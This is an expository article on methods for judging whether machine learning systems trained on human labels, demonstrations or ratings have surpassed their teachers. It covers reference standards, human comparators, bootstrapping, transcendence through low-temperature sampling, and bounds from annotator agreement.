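# Verifying that a system trained on human data has surpassed its teachers

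## What does it mean for a system to surpass its teachers?

Many machine learning systems learn from people. Go programs have learned from the recorded games of strong players, diagnostic software from scans that radiologists labelled, treatment models from hospital records, and chatbots from ratings of their answers. A teacher here is any person or model whose decisions, labels or ratings supply the training data. Developers often report that such a system has become better than its teachers. In Go this is easy to check, because the program can play the professionals. In other fields, the system can only be scored against answers that people gave, so it loses marks wherever it improves on them. If three radiologists overlook a tumour and the software finds it, a test based on their reports counts the finding as a false alarm. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) point out in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman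 Classifiers* that treating human labels as the truth assumes that people are superior to any model that learns from those labels.

How far a system can move away from its teachers depends partly on what it learns from them. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the system learns to do what a teacher did when faced with a given game position or patient, and the training includes nothing about how things turned out. Teachers who supply actions in this way are called demonstrators. Fitting labels is similar, except that the system learns to predict the word that a person attached to an image. Both methods reward matching the human answer, even when it is wrong. Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed record of past decisions, but the record includes a reward, such as whether the patient survived, and the system looks for the decision rule that would earn the most reward.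 It can therefore learn to avoid a demonstrator's bad decisions. In a fourth method, people rate the system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards outputs that they rate highly. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) observes that the system then learns from how people rate answers instead of how they write them, and that people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, differs from all four methods because the rules of the game determine who won.

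### Ground truth and reference standards

Ground truth is the correct answer or the real outcome, whether or not anyone can observe it. A reference standard is whatever evaluators use in its place to mark answers, such as a biopsy or the verdict of a panel. Medical researchers have long distinguished the two. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers want to know how well a scan detects lung cancer, but in most studies nobody can determine with certainty who has the disease, so the study can measure only how well the scan agrees with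 the reference standard. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction for classifiers, between true accuracy, which is the share of answers that match the ground truth, and agreement with pooled human labels. They complain that the two have been confused in many benchmarks.

The term "ground truth" makes this worse, because in medical AI it commonly means the reference standard itself, as *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, explains. A team that reports high accuracy against ground truth may therefore mean that its model agrees with an expert radiologist. *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing clinical AI, warns that an error in the reference standard can make a model look worse than it is, and that a model may look accurate because it reproduces an old clinical bias that the labels share.

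Changing the answer key can change a model's score substantially, even when the model stays the same. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) scored the language model GPT-4 on subjective labelling tasks against the majority vote of unaided annotators. Its average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.47. When the key came instead from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, the score on one label rose from 0.28 to 0.82 because the annotators' labels had changed. A more direct circularity appeared in veterinary medicine. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* studied commercial software that reads X-rays of dogs and cats. A commentary objects that the study classed each finding as normal or abnormal by the median opinion of the readers, one of which was the software. The study had no surgery, pathology or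 follow-up to settle disagreements, so nobody could tell which readers were right.

### Four things to beat

Suppose the truth is available after all. A claim to have surpassed people still needs a comparator, meaning the particular human performance against which the system competes. Cunningham sets out four. Write *a* for the correct answer to a question, *s* for the system's answer, *h*₁ to *h*ₘ for the answers of *m* people, and E for the average over all questions. Each standard requires the system's mean squared error, E[(*a* − *s*)²], to be no larger than some human error:

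- The weak standard uses the error of the average person, (1/*m*) Σᵢ E[(*a* − *h*ᵢ)²].
- The medium standard uses the error of everyone's answers averaged into one, E[(*a* − *h̄*)²], where *h̄* is the mean of the *m* answers.
- The strong standard uses the error of the best person, minᵢ E[(*a* − *h*ᵢ)²].
- The super-strong standard uses the error of the best person on each question, E[minᵢ (*a* − *h*ᵢ)²].

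The last two differ only in whether the minimum is taken outside or inside the average. Taking it outside selects one person for the whole test, while taking it inside selects the best person separately for each question. All four allow equality, so a tie is enough to meet the standard, though "surpass" ordinarily means to do better.

For yes/no questions, a majority vote replaces the averaged answer. A small example shows how much the comparators can differ. Three labellers, A, B and C, answer ten questions. A cross marks a wrong answer.

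| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | | | ✗ | 6 |
| B | | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | ✗ | 6 |
| C | | | | | | ✗ | ✗ | | | ✗ | 7 |
| Majority vote | | | ✗ | | | | | | | ✗ | 8 |
| Best answer per question | | | | | | | | | | ✗ | 9 |

The average labeller gets 6⅓ questions right, while the majority vote gets 8, because the other two outvote any error that only one person makes. A system that gets 8 right beats every labeller, so its developers could truthfully say that it outperforms the best human in the study, even though it ties the vote. Only question 10 tests for knowledge that none of the three had, and a system that tossed a coin would get it right half the time, so a real test needs many such questions. If the ten questions were marked by the majority vote instead of the truth, a flawless system would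 score 8, level with A and B.

Here the vote beats the best labeller, which makes the "medium" standard harder than the "strong" one. If C had missed only question 10, the order would reverse, because C would score 9 while the vote stayed at 8. Cunningham therefore says that the two standards cannot be ranked in general, and *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) found both orders among real readers. The study took the judgments of 13 chiropractors and radiologists on 300 X-rays of the lower spine, and of 14 more on MR images, and compared the majority vote of every possible trio with the trio's best member. It measured accuracy with Youden's index, which is the share of abnormal cases caught plus the share of normal cases cleared, minus one. The vote won when the three readers differed from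 each other by less than about 0.17 on this index, and the best reader won when they differed by more. The researchers identified the best reader on 70% of the images and ran the comparison on the rest. This precaution is worth copying, because a person chosen as best on the test itself came first partly by luck.

Luck matters most for the fourth comparator, which uses the right person for each question. Nobody could assemble that team without already knowing the answers, and the standard rises with every person added. If ten people toss coins to answer yes/no questions, at least one of them is right on all but about one question in a thousand. This is the hardest of the four standards, but plain averaging can meet it on numerical questions where people's errors regularly fall on opposite sides of the truth. If one person guesses 90, another guesses 110, and the truth is 100, the mean is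 exact and beats both of them. Cunningham holds that a system needs something beyond averaging and pooled expertise to meet this standard, which is right only for yes/no questions, where a vote cannot be correct if every voter is wrong.

*SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) compared language models with both the average crowdworker and the best crowdworker on each item, and whether the models count as "superhuman" depends almost entirely on which comparison is used. The models and three crowdworkers per item had to pick out the exact phrases that express emotion in a sentence. The average worker reached an F1 of 0.458, and the best worker on each item reached 0.672. Many of the 14 models beat the average worker. One, Qwen3-32B, also beat the best-worker score with 0.673, but its lead was smaller than the variation between its own runs. On five-sentence passages, the best model reached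 0.41, compared with 0.297 for the average worker and 0.506 for the best worker on each item.

### What else a claim has to fix

The comparison also has to be with the right people. A system that learned from specialists and then outscored general practitioners has not surpassed its teachers, and crowdworkers paid a few dollars an hour are a weak stand-in for people in general. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos et al., 2023) examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, a benchmark of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems had passed the human score on six of them. Most of the baselines came from a majority vote, but one was an average of individual scores, so the comparator changed between tasks. Where pay was recorded, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The systems took the full test, but the people usually answered only a sample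 of it, in one task just 3% of the items.

Whether an AI system outperforms people can depend on how long both have to work. *PaperBench* (2025) asked AI agents and eight people who held or were studying for machine learning doctorates to replicate published AI research. OpenAI's o1, long since superseded, led early on, while the human scores rose slowly, perhaps because people were still reading the paper. After 24 hours the humans were ahead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, requires any human baseline to state at least how long the participants had and what resources they could use. It adds that incentives also affect human scores, and that evaluators who make too little effort can underestimate people as well as models.

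Human baselines are harder to interpret when the people use AI tools. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), some of the baselines came from people who had eight hours and access to AI tools, which may have biased their scores upwards. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) compared an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 with people who used a coding assistant running the same model. Two people attempted each task, under a soft limit of four hours. The agent trailed the stronger person on most tasks and did no better than either person on three. This comparison fairly reflects present working conditions, but it measures what a person adds to the model more than how the model compares with a person.

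Measured accuracy also depends on which cases are tested. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's error rates vary with the setting and with how patients present. Fierenz and colleagues recommend that researchers specify in advance the population, the condition, the test, the measure of accuracy, and what to do when something interferes, such as a blurred scan. The last item matters because leaving out patients with inconclusive results can make a test look better than it is. Overlap between training and test cases can do the same for systems that learn from data. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a question-answering model that fell from 76% correct to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training.

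Anyone claiming that a system has surpassed its teachers should also state whether they mean average or worst-case performance. In the ten-question example, a system that missed only questions 8 and 9 would score 8 and beat every labeller, while failing the only two questions that all three labellers got right. Real systems have shown the same pattern. Cunningham quotes a 2021 paper on the Dynabench testing platform, which reported that models with superhuman benchmark scores still failed on simple challenge examples. The average may be all that matters for a film recommender, but a hospital using a system to read scans unsupervised would also want to know whether it fails on cases that people get right.

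A well-specified claim is rather long. For example, it might say that a system finds more biopsy-confirmed cancers than the best of the twelve radiologists who labelled its training set, at the same rate of false alarms. It would also specify that the chest scans come from consecutive patients at hospitals that supplied no training data, and that each radiologist works with the usual software and at the usual pace. Changing any of these details may make the claim false.

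### Where human opinion is the truth

For some tasks there is no fact behind the human answers. A sentence means, roughly, what the average reader takes it to mean. In content moderation, Cunningham notes, the right decision is typically whatever most of the paid raters say, or the considered judgment of a senior employee. On such tasks a system can outperform individual people, but not the judgment that defines the right answer. Suppose the ten questions above asked whether a post is offensive, and "offensive" simply meant that most of A, B and C think so. Question 10 would then have no correct answer apart from the vote. The vote would score 10 by definition, A and B would score 8, and C would score 7. A system that predicted the vote perfectly would beat each of the three people, since it would lack their individual quirks, but it could only tie the vote. It also could not beat the best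 human answer to each question, because at least one person always agrees with the majority.

A system has a little more room to surpass people if the truth is the opinion of a wider public and the panel is only a sample of it, because the system might predict the public's opinion better than three panellists do. Experts can also set the correct answers while amateurs provide the comparison. In the emotion task of Sampath and colleagues, two trained student workers agreed on the correct phrases, and untrained crowdworkers supplied the human scores. A system surpasses people on that task if it matches the two students' answers more closely than most of the crowdworkers do.

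One test for telling the two sorts of task apart is whether everyone could be wrong. All the readers of a scan can miss a tumour, and all the viewers of a blurred photograph can mistake a dog for a fox. It is much harder to see how every competent speaker could misunderstand an ordinary sentence. Cunningham offers one exception, a grammatical sentence made only of the word "buffalo" that hardly any reader can parse unprompted, but does not think such cases matter much. Disagreement is the more common problem. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that people differ over hate speech for cultural reasons, and even over whether one plain sentence follows from another. They argue that evaluators should score systems against several groups of annotators instead of one supposed truth. A moderation system could then be better than the average member of one group at predicting that group's verdicts,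 but worse than the average member of another group at predicting theirs.

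## How can a learner become better than the people it imitates?

A system that only copies people can still come closer to the truth than they do, provided the truth does not depend on what people think. Psychologists found this using linear equations. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. Each psychologist rated the same 861 patients from their questionnaire scores, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

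Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist, a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores that reproduced the person's ratings as closely as possible. The fitting did not use the patients' diagnoses, so each formula's only teacher was its psychologist. Yet 25 of the 29 formulas agreed better with the recorded diagnoses than the psychologists they copied. The gains were small. The typical correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. But the gains held up on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest, 79% still beat their psychologists.

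The formulas won because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently from one day to the next, while a formula always gives the same answer. On the other hand, a weighted sum loses whatever the psychologist saw in particular combinations of scores. Goldberg's equation for the change in correlation sets the two effects against each other:

gain = *G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

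Here *R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, *R*ₛ how well the fitted formula predicts the psychologist's ratings, and *G* how closely those two formulas agree. *C* is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and diagnoses that the formulas leave unexplained, so it measures insight that a weighted sum cannot express. The typical values were *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. Consistency therefore added about 0.072 and losing the insight subtracted about 0.045, for a net improvement of roughly 0.03.

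A formula can beat the psychologist it imitates and still do worse than the best psychologist. The best psychologist scored 0.39, well above the typical formula, although the best formula scored 0.43. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, because the averaging had already removed most of the noise. Goldberg also quotes a warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about how much some piece of information matters, the formula will weight it wrongly too.

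Later reviews confirmed the effect, mainly for people with little experience. Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) covers 52 judgment tasks from 35 studies, including stock forecasts and predictions of violence by psychiatric patients. The formulas beat the people they copied on 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10, so there may have been no gain for them. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2007) analysed 259 task environments and also found that the advantage shrinks as judges gain experience. It suggests that experts use cues in ways that a linear formula cannot capture.

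### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best teacher

A language model learns from many people at once and produces a probability for every possible answer instead of a single rating. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a model can achieve "transcendence", which they define as a model trained only to imitate earning more reward than the best of its teachers.

Suppose there are *k* experts, and expert *i* answers question *x* with *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question, the training data follow the mixture

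*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*).

A model with unlimited data and capacity learns exactly this mixture. Sampling an answer from it amounts to picking an expert at random and giving that expert's answer. Now write *R*(*f*) for the average reward that a way of answering earns. Reward is linear in the probabilities, so

*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ).

If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, their imitator scores the average, 60. An average cannot exceed the highest score in it, so neither a bigger model nor more data will lift the imitator above the best expert.

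Developers can, however, adjust how the model picks its answers, usually by setting the temperature, τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a chess model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then at temperature 1 it plays them in those proportions, while at 0.1 it plays the leading move more than 99% of the time. Low-temperature sampling acts as a vote, because as the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the most probable answer, which is the one with the most support among its teachers. Zhang and colleagues prove that every sufficiently low temperature produces transcendence if, and only if, always choosing the most probable answer beats the best expert.

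This can happen even with a single teacher. Imagine a chess player who finds the best move 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from ten legal moves, one of which is best. The player is right 73% of the time, and so is a model that samples from a perfect copy of the player's habits. The same model at a temperature near zero is always right, because the best move has a probability of 0.73 and every other move has 0.03. It is essentially Goldberg's result again. But the method depends on the teacher's most common answer being correct. If a player falls into a particular trap 60% of the time, the low-temperature copy falls into it every time.

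A learner can also surpass teachers who specialise in different subjects. Suppose there are three experts, three equally common subjects and questions with four options. Each expert is always right in one subject and guesses evenly among the options in the other two, so each scores 50% overall. A learner that imitates all three equally gives the right answer a probability of one half and each wrong answer one sixth. Sampling from these probabilities also scores 50%, but choosing the most probable answer is always right. This requires the guesses to be random, because two non-specialists who believe the same falsehood would outvote the specialist.

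### How shared errors weaken a vote

How much a vote helps depends on how many judges there are and on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time on yes/no questions, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With eleven judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If all the judges make identical errors, the vote is right 60% of the time however many judges vote.

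Real groups fall in between, often because some questions mislead nearly everyone. If each judge is right 75% of the time on seven out of ten questions, but only 25% of the time on the other three, each judge still averages 60%.

| Judges voting | Independent errors | Some misleading questions | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% | 60% |
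| 101 | 98% | 70% | 60% |

When misleading questions are included, the vote's overall accuracy can't exceed 70%, because a large group gets all of the misleading ones wrong. A vote of eleven judges is right on about 97% of the ordinary questions but only 3% of the misleading ones, where a single judge is right 25% of the time. Lowering a model's temperature can likewise raise its average accuracy while making it reliably wrong wherever most of its teachers were wrong.

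### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained language models of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They capped the skill of the teachers by training one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each game was plain text, a list of moves followed by the result. The models received no rules, no picture of the board and no reward for winning.

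Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at each of three difficulty levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, well above every player in their training data. On such rating scales, a 500-point lead corresponds to an expected score of roughly 95%. The advantage disappeared at high temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its teachers at any temperature.

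The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games played by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders and keeps the ordinary good moves.

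Diversity may also explain why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way. They measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. The moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. This evidence is suggestive, but most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once, so the measurement misses much of the middle of the game, where many blunders happen. There are also only three datasets, and they differ in skill as well as variety. A simulation with five artificial experts gives cleaner support, since the student beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low.

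None of these models comes close to the best human players. Lichess gives new accounts a rating of 1500, and by Stockfish's estimates the model capped at 1000 would lose more games than it won against the engine's weakest tested setting. The models' lead over their teachers also fell from about 500 points to 200 and then to nothing as the teachers improved, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to surpass grandmasters by imitation alone. Strong players make fewer careless errors, and a vote cannot correct a misjudgment that they share. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

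### Choosing and combining experts

Voting is one of three ways of using many teachers that Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They call it skill denoising. In skill selection, the model follows whichever teachers know the subject. In skill generalization, it combines facts that no single teacher knew together. Systems that also learn from rewards can join the good parts of different demonstrators' records. The researchers tested all three ways by training language models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a network of facts. The facts concerned fictional people and places, so the models could not have picked up the answers anywhere else.

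For denoising, each expert had the right answer to a fixed share of the facts and a random wrong answer to the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The right answer can get the most votes without a majority, because on a typical fact about 20 experts agree on it while the other 80 are spread over many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own level.

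Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people who lack expertise often share their misconceptions. Skill selection can overcome this if people write mostly about what they know. For example, suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, for an average of 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples directly from what it has learned will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time in both fields. It beats both teachers' averages without lowering the temperature. The earlier proof does not rule this out, because it applies only when every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

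For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both by this route:

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0,

where *r* is the reward each expert would earn on a question and *g* is the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about it. Put simply, the better-informed expert must tend to be the one writing. In the experiment, experts who each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts could together train a model to near-perfect accuracy, if there were enough of them and they kept to their own areas. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about things they did not know. Some subjects attract the wrong writers. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as cases where the most talkative people may be the least accurate, and there an imitator could do worse than the average person.

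With denoising and selection, a model can at most match the best answer that any teacher gave to each question. Skill generalization can produce answers that no teacher could give. Suppose one expert knows which company a person works for and another knows which country the company is in. Neither can say which country the person's employer is in, but a model trained on both might. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. The model then correctly answered 34% of two-step questions that combined different experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which words tend to occur together. It could recall nearly all the separate facts, so the difficulty lay in combining them. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, accuracy rose above 60%.

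The model did answer questions that none of its teachers could answer, but the result is limited. A person who had read all the paragraphs could have done the same, because the answers followed from facts the teachers had supplied. The taxonomy leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, and their experiments do not show a model finding a fact that nobody knew.

### Learning from records of the world

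*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that imitation can produce such discoveries because people write down many things they could not have predicted. Its example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets night after night in the late 1500s without discovering the laws behind them. An AI trained to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal would get little help from his theories, because Mars does not follow them. Training would reward whatever inside the model worked out how Mars actually moves, including when it would appear to reverse direction in the sky.

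The argument exposes a real gap in the idea that human data set a ceiling. When Brahe writes down a measurement, the planet's position determines the answer, so the text contains information that he does not understand. With a diagnosis or a chess move, the model has to match a person's own judgment. Many text collections contain both kinds of material, and the wording of a prompt may decide which kind the model draws on. Cunningham suggests that if a model answers "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" as people would, it might still do better at completing the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". A test that only asked questions could therefore miss some of what the model had learned.

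In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a modern version of the Brahe example to test whether prediction leads to understanding in practice. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict the next positions. The model predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

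Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's account of gravity. If it had, it should have needed only a little further training to predict the force on each planet, since the force is a simple function of the masses and the distance. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used software to search for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

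The experiment supports the claim that a model can predict observations very accurately without a teacher who understands them, although its data were far cleaner and more plentiful than Brahe's. It also counts against the claim that better prediction must bring scientific insight. Training rewards any method that predicts well enough, and for a planet orbiting a sun, fitting an ellipse is sufficient. Johannes Kepler worked out the ellipses from Brahe's data decades before Newton explained them.

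The result also depends on how the model is built. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to how positions were encoded by Vafa and colleagues, whose model divided each axis into 7,000 bins. Each bin was represented by a vector that started out random, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. Even after training, the model's internal map of space was blurry. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. This works because, over short time steps, Newton's laws make the next position depend only on the current one and the one before.

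Liu and colleagues describe these changes as simple and general, and none of them contains the law of gravity. But the researchers already knew the law they were looking for when they decided how much of the past to hide from the model. Scientists studying an unexplained phenomenon would have to try many such restrictions without knowing which was right. They could test each model on new observations, but good predictions alone would not tell them whether it had learned the underlying law, as Newton did, or only the pattern that law produces, as Kepler did.

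Language models trained only on old texts offer a more direct test, because their answers can be checked against later science. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the aims of a project built around a model trained on text from before 1931. One aim is to explore a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes another model, first trained on text from before 1900 and then trained with reinforcement learning to explain observations that contradicted the physics of the time, such as the photoelectric effect. Success there would not settle whether imitation is enough, because the training singles out the puzzling observations and rewards the model for reasoning about them.

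## What can agreement with fallible human labels prove?

A system can become more accurate than the people it imitates by removing their random errors, but evaluators often have only more labels from similar people to test it against, so they can measure only how often its answers match those labels. The same rate of agreement can imply different levels of accuracy, depending on how the system's mistakes relate to the labellers' mistakes.

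Take a set of yes/no questions, a system that is right with probability *m*, and labels that are right with probability *h*. Suppose the errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to fail on questions where the label is wrong. The two match whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)

If the labels are 90% accurate, a perfect system scores 0.90, because it is marked wrong wherever a label is wrong. A second person as accurate as the labeler scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.8 of a point to the score, so the better system still scores higher, although its score understates its accuracy.

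However, systems that learn from labels are unlikely to make errors that are independent of the labeller's. A system that gave the labeller's answer 95% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, at random, would score 0.95 for agreement, higher than a perfect system's 0.90. Its true accuracy would be only 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, below the labeller's 0.90.

| System | Score against the labels | True accuracy | True accuracies consistent with the score |
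|---|---|---|---|
| Second human, independent errors | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Perfect system | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| Near-copy of the labeller | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The last column assumes that evaluators know the labels are 90% accurate but know nothing about how the errors overlap. A system that scores 0.90 could then be flawless or wrong on a fifth of the questions. A score above 0.90 means the system makes some errors. If only 90% of the labels are right and a system matches 95% of them, it must be repeating wrong labels on at least 5% of the questions.

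Shared errors can even reverse a ranking, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose yes/no labels are 84% accurate, and two systems are right wherever the labels are right. One system also corrects 4 of the 16 wrong labels in every hundred, and the other corrects 10. Their true accuracies are 88% and 94%, but they score 96% and 90% against the labels, because each correction is marked wrong. Dorner and colleagues tested ten leading models of mid-2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using answers from Llama 3 70B as the key. Llama 3 70B gets 79% of the test right, and the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one.

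There is some evidence that models pick up the habits of particular labellers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, as described in the blog post *Annotators vs. Tasks*, found that models scored better when given the identity of each item's labeller. The models could also identify the most productive labellers from their work. Testing a system on labels from new people stops it from scoring better by learning such personal quirks, but it can still score better by learning mistakes that most people make.

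### Is inter-annotator agreement a ceiling?

A system can agree with human labellers more often than they agree with each other. The perfect system above scores 0.90 against labellers whose agreement with each other is only 0.82. Many researchers have nevertheless treated inter-annotator agreement as the highest score a system could reach.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the claim that agreement between annotators limits a system's performance in papers in prominent journals, university lectures and slides by a well-known textbook's authors. They also cited 20 systems, reported in six papers, that agreed with annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. The tasks ranged from finding terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. The creators of SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of how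 similar words are, collected it partly because systems had reached the supposed ceiling on older datasets. Richie and colleagues argued that researchers could still have used the older ratings to improve their systems.

Researchers simulated two annotators to find out when a model can agree with its labellers more than they agree with each other. The annotators answered yes or no with probabilities that depended on one number attached to each item. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on the pooled labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 between the annotators themselves. Like Goldberg's formulas, the model scored higher because it was more consistent than the annotators it learned from.

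Richie and colleagues then made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for saying yes, and let them use information the model could not see. The model still came out ahead under a broad range of conditions, but fell behind when the hidden information mattered enough. Agreement among annotators also roughly predicted the model's score, with a correlation of 0.48 across the original simulations. This may be why the idea of a ceiling has lasted, since labels from people who disagree a lot tend to be hard for both other people and machines to match.

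If a system's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, its highest possible expected score is the accuracy of the labels, which is greater than the labellers' agreement with each other. If the system shares those errors, it can score higher. Exceeding the labellers' agreement with each other is therefore weak evidence that a system has surpassed them, since a near-copy of one labeller does so easily while being less accurate than that labeller.

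### Certifying a system without an answer key

Xu and colleagues distinguish a system's true accuracy from its agreement with human labels, and their method does not require evaluators to know how accurate the labels are. They calculate the highest true accuracy the average labeller could have and the lowest the system could have. If the system's minimum is above the labeller's maximum, the system is more accurate than the average labeller.

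The human maximum comes from how often labellers agree. Two labellers must give the same answer whenever both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that the labellers' successes are positively correlated, meaning that if one person gets an item right, another is at least as likely as usual to get it right. For labellers *i* and *j*, with true accuracies *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, this gives

P(same answer) ≥ P(both right) ≥ *h*ᵢ*h*ⱼ.

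Averaging over all pairs turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy, so

average true accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement).

For two labellers who are each right 90% of the time and agree on 82% of items, the bound is √0.82, or about 0.906. If people share mistakes, they agree more often without being more accurate, and the bound rises. This error is safe because it makes it harder for a system to qualify.

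The proof also pairs each labeller with themselves, and such a pair always agrees. With only a few labellers, this inflates the bound considerably. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a version that leaves out the self-pairs, which is tighter but no longer guaranteed to hold. For example, two labellers who are right 100% and 60% of the time agree on 60% of the items, so this version gives a bound of √0.6, or about 0.77, which is below their true average accuracy of 0.80. The risk of such an error is smaller when the labellers for each item come from a large pool, as they did in the benchmarks Xu and colleagues studied.

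For the system's minimum, they use its ordinary score, which is its agreement with the labellers' combined answer, usually a majority vote. The score differs from true accuracy only because of items where the vote is wrong:

true accuracy − score = P(vote wrong, system right) − P(vote wrong, system repeats the error).

The system's accuracy is at least as high as the score if it corrects wrong votes at least as often as it repeats them. To ensure this, Xu and colleagues assume that when the vote is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. They call the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it.

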